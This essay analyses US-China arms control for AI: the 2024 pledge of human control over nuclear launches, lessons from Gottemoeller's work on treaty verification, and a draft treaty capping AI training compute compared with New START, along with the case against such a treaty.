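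The Soviet Perimeter system of the 1980s raises the same problem with older technology. According to former Soviet officers, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders, a small crew in a bunker could order a launch. A person would still give the last order, but nearly everything the crew knew would come from the machine, so reasonable people could disagree about whether this was human control.

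Checking this kind of pledge would be even harder. A government that let a rival examine its command software could reveal how to jam or deceive it. Satellites can't show whether a warning centre has installed a new model, and a system that passed an inspection could be running different software hours later. The rival would also need to know whether officers under pressure always accept the computer's recommendation, because if they do, a rule requiring their approval makes little difference.

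### Making the pledge concrete

Several writers want the two countries to build on the 2024 statement. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), makes meaningful human control the first of five principles for using AI in this field and applies it to the whole decision-making process, not only the launch order. In *US China 1st Nuclear Steps* (2025), Matthew Bunn of Harvard lists possible first steps, including reaffirming that humans make launch decisions and agreeing not to interfere with satellites and other means of verification, the promise that lapsed with New START. Chatham House suggested that Trump and Xi reaffirm the statement and set up an AI hotline, and the September channel at least partly serves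 as that hotline.

Reaffirming the pledge would show that it still holds under a new president, but it wouldn't settle what counts as human control. Governments could make more progress by agreeing on practices to follow at home. For example, they could promise that no alarm will reach a leader based on one AI system alone, that officers can see the original sensor readings, and that every warning comes with an honest estimate of its uncertainty. Each country could also explain how it trains its officers to question the software, without sharing the software itself. Governments couldn't fully verify any of this, but officials could at least ask each other precise questions about it.

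A more ambitious project could build on the 1988 experiment, though Gottemoeller has not proposed one for AI. American and Chinese engineers could build a mock warning system that used invented data and none of either country's real software. They could feed it realistic launch data, decoys and corrupted readings, then have officers from both countries judge the alarms with and without AI assistance. If officers with the AI accepted far more false alarms than those without it, both governments would learn that human approval was a weak safeguard. The project would reveal nothing about the systems either country actually uses, so it would do less than the 1988 tests, which helped make it possible to verify an existing limit. It would mainly give the two governments a shared, tested idea of what human control requires.

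### Whether an uncheckable pledge helps

Chatham House argues that the 2024 statement reduced concern that major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions and, perhaps more importantly, showed that they could agree on something in this area. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had called for such a commitment before China made it, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that it was a valuable first step but that much work remained. Gottemoeller does not comment on the statement in the works discussed here, but in 2021 she made a related argument that a declaration promising not to target second-strike forces would provide a normative basis for other restraints, some of which countries could verify.

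Sceptics reply that the promise was easy to make. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the statement "low-hanging fruit", because fully autonomous nuclear weapons were never very likely. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives some reasons why they were unlikely. An opponent could manipulate the data going into an AI system, and nobody has data from real nuclear wars to train it on. US law also calls for a human in the loop. On this view, leaders ruled out something they had no wish to do, and the public may now believe that leaders have dealt with AI in nuclear command when they have hardly addressed its use in warning systems.

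The sceptics may underestimate the temptation to automate nuclear retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a leader would really order retaliation, but a machine that retaliates automatically leaves less room for doubt. A government that feared losing its leaders or its hidden weapons in a surprise attack would have another reason to automate. If those pressures grow, the 2024 promise will become harder to keep, and it will be useful to have made it already.

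For now, most governments have their own reasons to keep the promise, because few leaders want a machine to be able to start a war without them. The lack of inspections is therefore less serious than it would be for a limit on warheads, where a country might gain by cheating. Governments have less reason to show the same restraint with warning systems, because faster analysis looks like a military advantage and the risk of a false alarm is easy to underestimate. Chatham House's argument is reasonable for the launch decision, but it gives little reassurance about how warnings are analyzed in the minutes before that decision.

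## Verifying limits on AI: what carries over from nuclear treaties

Inspectors would struggle to find out what software a warning centre is running. A limit on training large AI models might be easier to verify, because the training takes thousands of specialized chips. Gottemoeller does not seem to have proposed such a limit. But between 2011 and 2014 she gave several talks on how new technology could help verify compliance with nuclear treaties, and she has twice commented on how far arms control can apply to software. Other people have done the work on verifying AI agreements.

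### Balloons, tweets and tablets

In her Stanford lecture *From the Manhattan Project to the Cloud*, Gottemoeller (2011) asked whether public data and social networks could help governments verify treaties. Her main example was a 2009 contest in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, moored ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. More than 4,300 teams entered. A team from MIT won in under nine hours by rewarding people both for spotting a balloon and for recruiting others to look.

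She imagined a "public verification challenge" along the same lines. A country that had agreed to deep nuclear cuts could invite its citizens, under international supervision, to search for missiles in the woods or a secret reactor in the desert. She wasn't sure that this would work for caves and underground sites, or that governments could be kept from rigging it. She did not mention that the balloon contestants knew there were ten to find, whereas treaty monitors have to judge whether anything is still hidden. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that nothing is there.

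Some of her other examples relied on public information. Laila Shereen Sakr, a doctoral student, wrote a program that found spikes in certain words in Arabic tweets from Libya and anticipated the fall of Tripoli to within a few hours. Tamara Patton, a master's student, used free satellite images and basic trigonometry to build 3-D models of Pakistan's Khushab plutonium complex and study its capacity. Gottemoeller thought such work could help governments decide where to point their expensive satellites. Patton's method is the closest to what an AI treaty would need, because the size of a data centre and its cooling equipment roughly indicates how many chips it holds.

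Two years later, Gottemoeller (2013), in *Mobilizing Ingenuity To Strengthen Global Security*, a speech at the South by Southwest conference in Texas, discussed the devices people carry. The accelerometers that tell tablets which way is up can also detect small earth tremors. If tablets all over a country shook at once, the cause might be an earthquake or an illicit nuclear test, and data from official sensors would be needed to determine which. She also wanted inspectors to have an app that showed the readings from every sensor in a building. She called networks of devices like these tablets "ubiquitous sensing" and found them exciting, but by 2021 she was using the same phrase to describe a threat to hidden missiles.

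In 2012, the State Department held a public contest asking how ordinary people could support openness in arms control. More than 500 people showed interest. Lovely Umayam, a graduate student, won with Bombshelltoe, an educational website about culture and nuclear issues. A runner-up proposed an online game about checking treaty compliance. The contest was meant mainly to educate the public, and Gottemoeller planned a second one for tools that inspectors could use.

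Physics Today's *Key US official calls for new technologies to better verify nuclear pacts* (2014) reports Gottemoeller discussing the risks of societal verification, in which members of the public help to check compliance. She said that a network of tablets would have to protect its owners' identities, and that a person who reported a violation might come to harm. Her department had also asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, whether information from open sources could be treated as authoritative. In 2011 she had warned that such information is easy to manipulate and that people in some countries are not free to collect it. This is a serious weakness, because the governments that most need watching often punish informants. She always presented these methods as additions to inspections and satellites.

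Gottemoeller has remained interested in monitoring sites from outside. *Nuclear safety monitoring under restricted access*, an August 2026 article that CISAC lists among her publications, applies remote sensing and open-source intelligence (the analysis of public material such as commercial satellite images) to the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

Other studies of the plant give an idea of how much these methods can reveal. Images published by Greenpeace show fortified positions and military vehicles parked under elevated structures, but the analysts who studied them could only infer who would man the positions. When shapes appeared on the plant's roofs, Darya Dolzikova of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, could not tell whether they were connected to the explosives that Ukrainian intelligence had warned about. In RUSI's *New satellite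 images show unidentifiable shapes at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant*, she says that independent images help to test claims but also show why international inspectors need access. A secret data centre would be harder to study than the plant, because someone would have to find it first.

### Hardware and software

In her Stanford lecture, Gottemoeller called "cyber arms control" a confusing term. Nuclear treaties limit large pieces of hardware with an unquestioned military purpose, while cyber weapons are easy to obtain, have civilian uses and are usually visible only in their effects. She said the physical limits governments put on missiles could not apply to cyber weapons. She preferred to start with confidence-building measures, and suggested that the US-Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers might transmit notices of cyber threats and incidents.

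In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller made a similar point about new technologies in general, writing that the simple hardware limits of past treaties "will not be enough" where software dominates. But she added that the sensors and data analysis that threaten hidden missiles would also make agreements easier to verify.

Limits on advanced AI could apply to software or hardware. A finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, so Gottemoeller's objection fully applies to a ban on possessing one. Training the model takes a building full of chips and a lot of electricity, which is much closer to what treaties have limited before.

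Her 2014 talk included a precedent that may be more useful for AI than the tablets. Under the "megatons to megawatts" programme, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into fuel for American reactors. The United States wanted to confirm that the uranium came from dismantled weapons, but its inspectors could visit only once a year. Russia strongly opposed American instruments on its processing lines. It accepted them when it realized that continuous monitoring would also help it check that the United States was not putting the diluted uranium back into weapons. This suggests that a government may tolerate intrusive monitoring if it gets some assurance in return. Data centres also run day and night, so an annual visit would miss most of what they do.

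### A draft AI agreement compared with New START

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would mainly limit compute, the chips and processing capacity used to train and run AI models. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The cap is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ operations to train.

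| | New START | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties count | Deployed warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers | Operations used in training, and AI chips |
| What they declare | Numbers, locations and identifiers of weapons, with notices of changes | AI chips, and training above 10²² operations |
| What inspectors visit | Declared bases, up to 18 times a year | Monitored data centres, and suspicious sites through challenge inspections |
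| What is visible from outside | Silos, submarines and bombers | Large data centres, power use and chip shipments |
| What is easy to miss | Extra warheads on a missile | Small groups of chips, copied models and better algorithms |

The draft and New START are most alike in how they would track hardware. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so monitors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre, much as New START's identifiers let each side follow a missile. Chips already in use are harder to track, and the draft relies on intelligence agencies and police to find them using supply records, power consumption and whistleblowers. New START didn't have to begin with such a search because the two countries had already exchanged data on their forces under START I.

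Inspectors would also have to learn more at each site. Under New START they counted covered warheads and did not need to know anything about the design. At a data centre they would have to find out what the chips were doing, starting with whether they were training a new model or running an existing one, and they might learn commercial and military secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons for AI from three types of nuclear agreement, calls for affordable ways to check chips while protecting privacy. These methods would protect a data centre's secrets as the covers protected warhead designs.

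The draft would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. New START, which limited weapons, had no comparable rule about research. Verifying compliance with this rule would depend on interviews and whistleblowers, which raises Gottemoeller's worry about harm to people who report violations. An engineer who reported on a secret government project would risk much more than someone who lends a tablet to an earthquake network.

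### What a training cap could miss

If a country hid 1,000 chips, each doing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would reach the training cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. They would pass 10²², the point at which monitoring should begin, in about seven hours. With cooling, they might draw one or two megawatts, no more than many factories use, so satellites could easily miss them. New START's full data exchanges were six months apart, long enough for this cluster to finish six training runs at the cap. A cluster of 100 chips would need more than nine months for one.

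Gottemoeller's talks in 2011 and 2013 both used a standard for effective verification from Paul Nitze, an earlier American arms negotiator. Verification is good enough if it detects any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the cheater the benefit. An illegal warhead stays on its missile, where a later inspection may still find it. Once an illegal training run ends, however, the country can copy the finished model to another site and switch the chips to legal work, so discovering the run a year later would be of little use. A treaty limiting training runs would therefore need continuous monitoring, or at least inspections within days of a suspicious sign.

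Better algorithms would weaken the cap even if no one cheated. If the compute needed for a given result halved every year, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 8×10²⁴, twice the amount used for DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their draft lets the parties change the thresholds, but they would have to keep agreeing to tighten them. New START's ceilings did not need regular cuts to remain as strict, because a warhead was about as destructive in 2026 as in 2011.

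The draft also lets people keep using existing models. Developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers, which transfers some of the larger model's ability with far less compute. A cap on training wouldn't cover the smaller run if it stayed below the threshold.

### How much uncertainty to accept

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections would provide reassurance, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they would also give each side a chance to spy. The two governments never agreed on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed later that year still allowed underground tests. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both inspection numbers were political judgments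 about how much uncertainty to accept, not scientific findings.

To see why, suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but they still could not be certain of finding the test. Whether the risk of being caught would deter a cheater also depends on what the cheater would gain and lose, which seismology can't measure.

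Opponents of the ban also used technical doubts to argue against it. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Critics assumed the conditions that made this easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Daley expects similar arguments over the size of hidden training run that monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly they must detect it. Better technology might not settle these arguments. A government that fears spying will share less data, so its rival will have more doubts and demand more access, which will make the first government more afraid. AI could make this worse by extracting more information from the same records. Even simple logs of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

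Research on past treaties supports Daley's emphasis on politics. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, scored treaties by how intensively they were verified. New START scored 56.84 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. When a treaty's score did not match the danger of the weapons it covered, the politics of the negotiations better explained the score. A companion article from AMC Insights (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight.

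The best reply to Daley is Nitze's standard, as Gottemoeller used it. Under that standard, verification depends on how large a violation would matter and how soon the other side must know. In the example above, monitors would have to find the 1,000 chips within about four weeks but could miss a few dozen. Governments would still have to decide what counts as significant, so Daley is right that the final choice is political. But the standard makes it harder to claim that every possible evasion ruins a treaty. Daley proposes that the two countries test monitoring systems together before their positions harden, which is compatible with this standard. His precedent is an international group of scientists that spent two decades developing the methods later used in the 1996 test-ban treaty, though he says AI would need much shorter cycles.

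### Whether AI is too hard to verify

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thinks the nuclear comparison has some merit, but that limits on AI would be harder to verify. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that algorithms are much harder to count than missiles, and that discovering everything an algorithm can do is harder still. The same model can speed up medical research and help to kill people. Private companies lead AI development in the United States, and some of the danger comes from terrorists or from AI systems themselves.

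*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares verifying limits on AI with verifying the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Experts on both sides could check that measurement against an objective standard, but no comparable test can establish what harm an AI system might do.

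*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* best answers Sullivan by proposing to monitor chips instead of algorithms. It argues that with enough preparation, verifying limits on large-scale AI development would be no harder than problems that nuclear arms control managed successfully. The preparation would include developing methods for checking chips and building a basic monitoring system early, so that governments could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also describes verification as potentially workable, but lists secrecy and the burden of proving a negative among the difficulties.

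This answers Sullivan's point about large training runs but not about what finished models can do. Daley defends monitoring compute for now but calls it a warning indicator rather than a measure of capability. Some models already gain new abilities, without new training, by computing for longer when they answer a question.

### The case for refusing

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any such agreement. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side ignored it. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so slowing everyone else down would help it. They also consider it a category error to apply the counting and capping of arms control to a general-purpose technology, because the same model can write a legal brief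 and then a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this last argument. They would rather deny China chips, manufacturing tools and expertise.

Sullivan gives the best reply to their political argument. He agrees that the United States should compete hard and keep its lead, but says this competition is why the two countries need to talk about the risks. He also knows that talks can be slow, since the single sentence on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. But his argument for talks does not by itself justify a cap, and Dodge and Hochberg's warning about cheating is stronger for AI than for warheads, because a hidden training run could be over in a month.

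Their technical argument is weaker, because it conflicts with the policy they recommend. They say that nobody can inspect or cap computing power, but they want export controls that cover physical chips, cloud access and chips already in circulation. Enforcing those controls would require much of the tracking that a treaty would. Their evidence of leaks, including three men charged in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips, counts against export controls as well as a treaty. A treaty might have one advantage, since China would have agreed to help account for its chips.

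Dodge and Hochberg also point to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology and ended up helping weapons programmes in some countries. The example is directly relevant to the draft agreement, which suggests rewarding members with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

Much of the disagreement is about how much a lead in AI is worth. New START limited two countries with similar arsenals, neither of which could disarm the other. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up America's lead, but think this is worth it to avoid extinction. A government that thought the lead could become permanent, and didn't share their fear of extinction, would have little reason to sign. Daley therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which both countries keep developing AI but must declare large training runs and let the other side monitor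 them. This would be more like New START's notifications than its ceilings, and it could appeal to governments that were unsure who would end up ahead.
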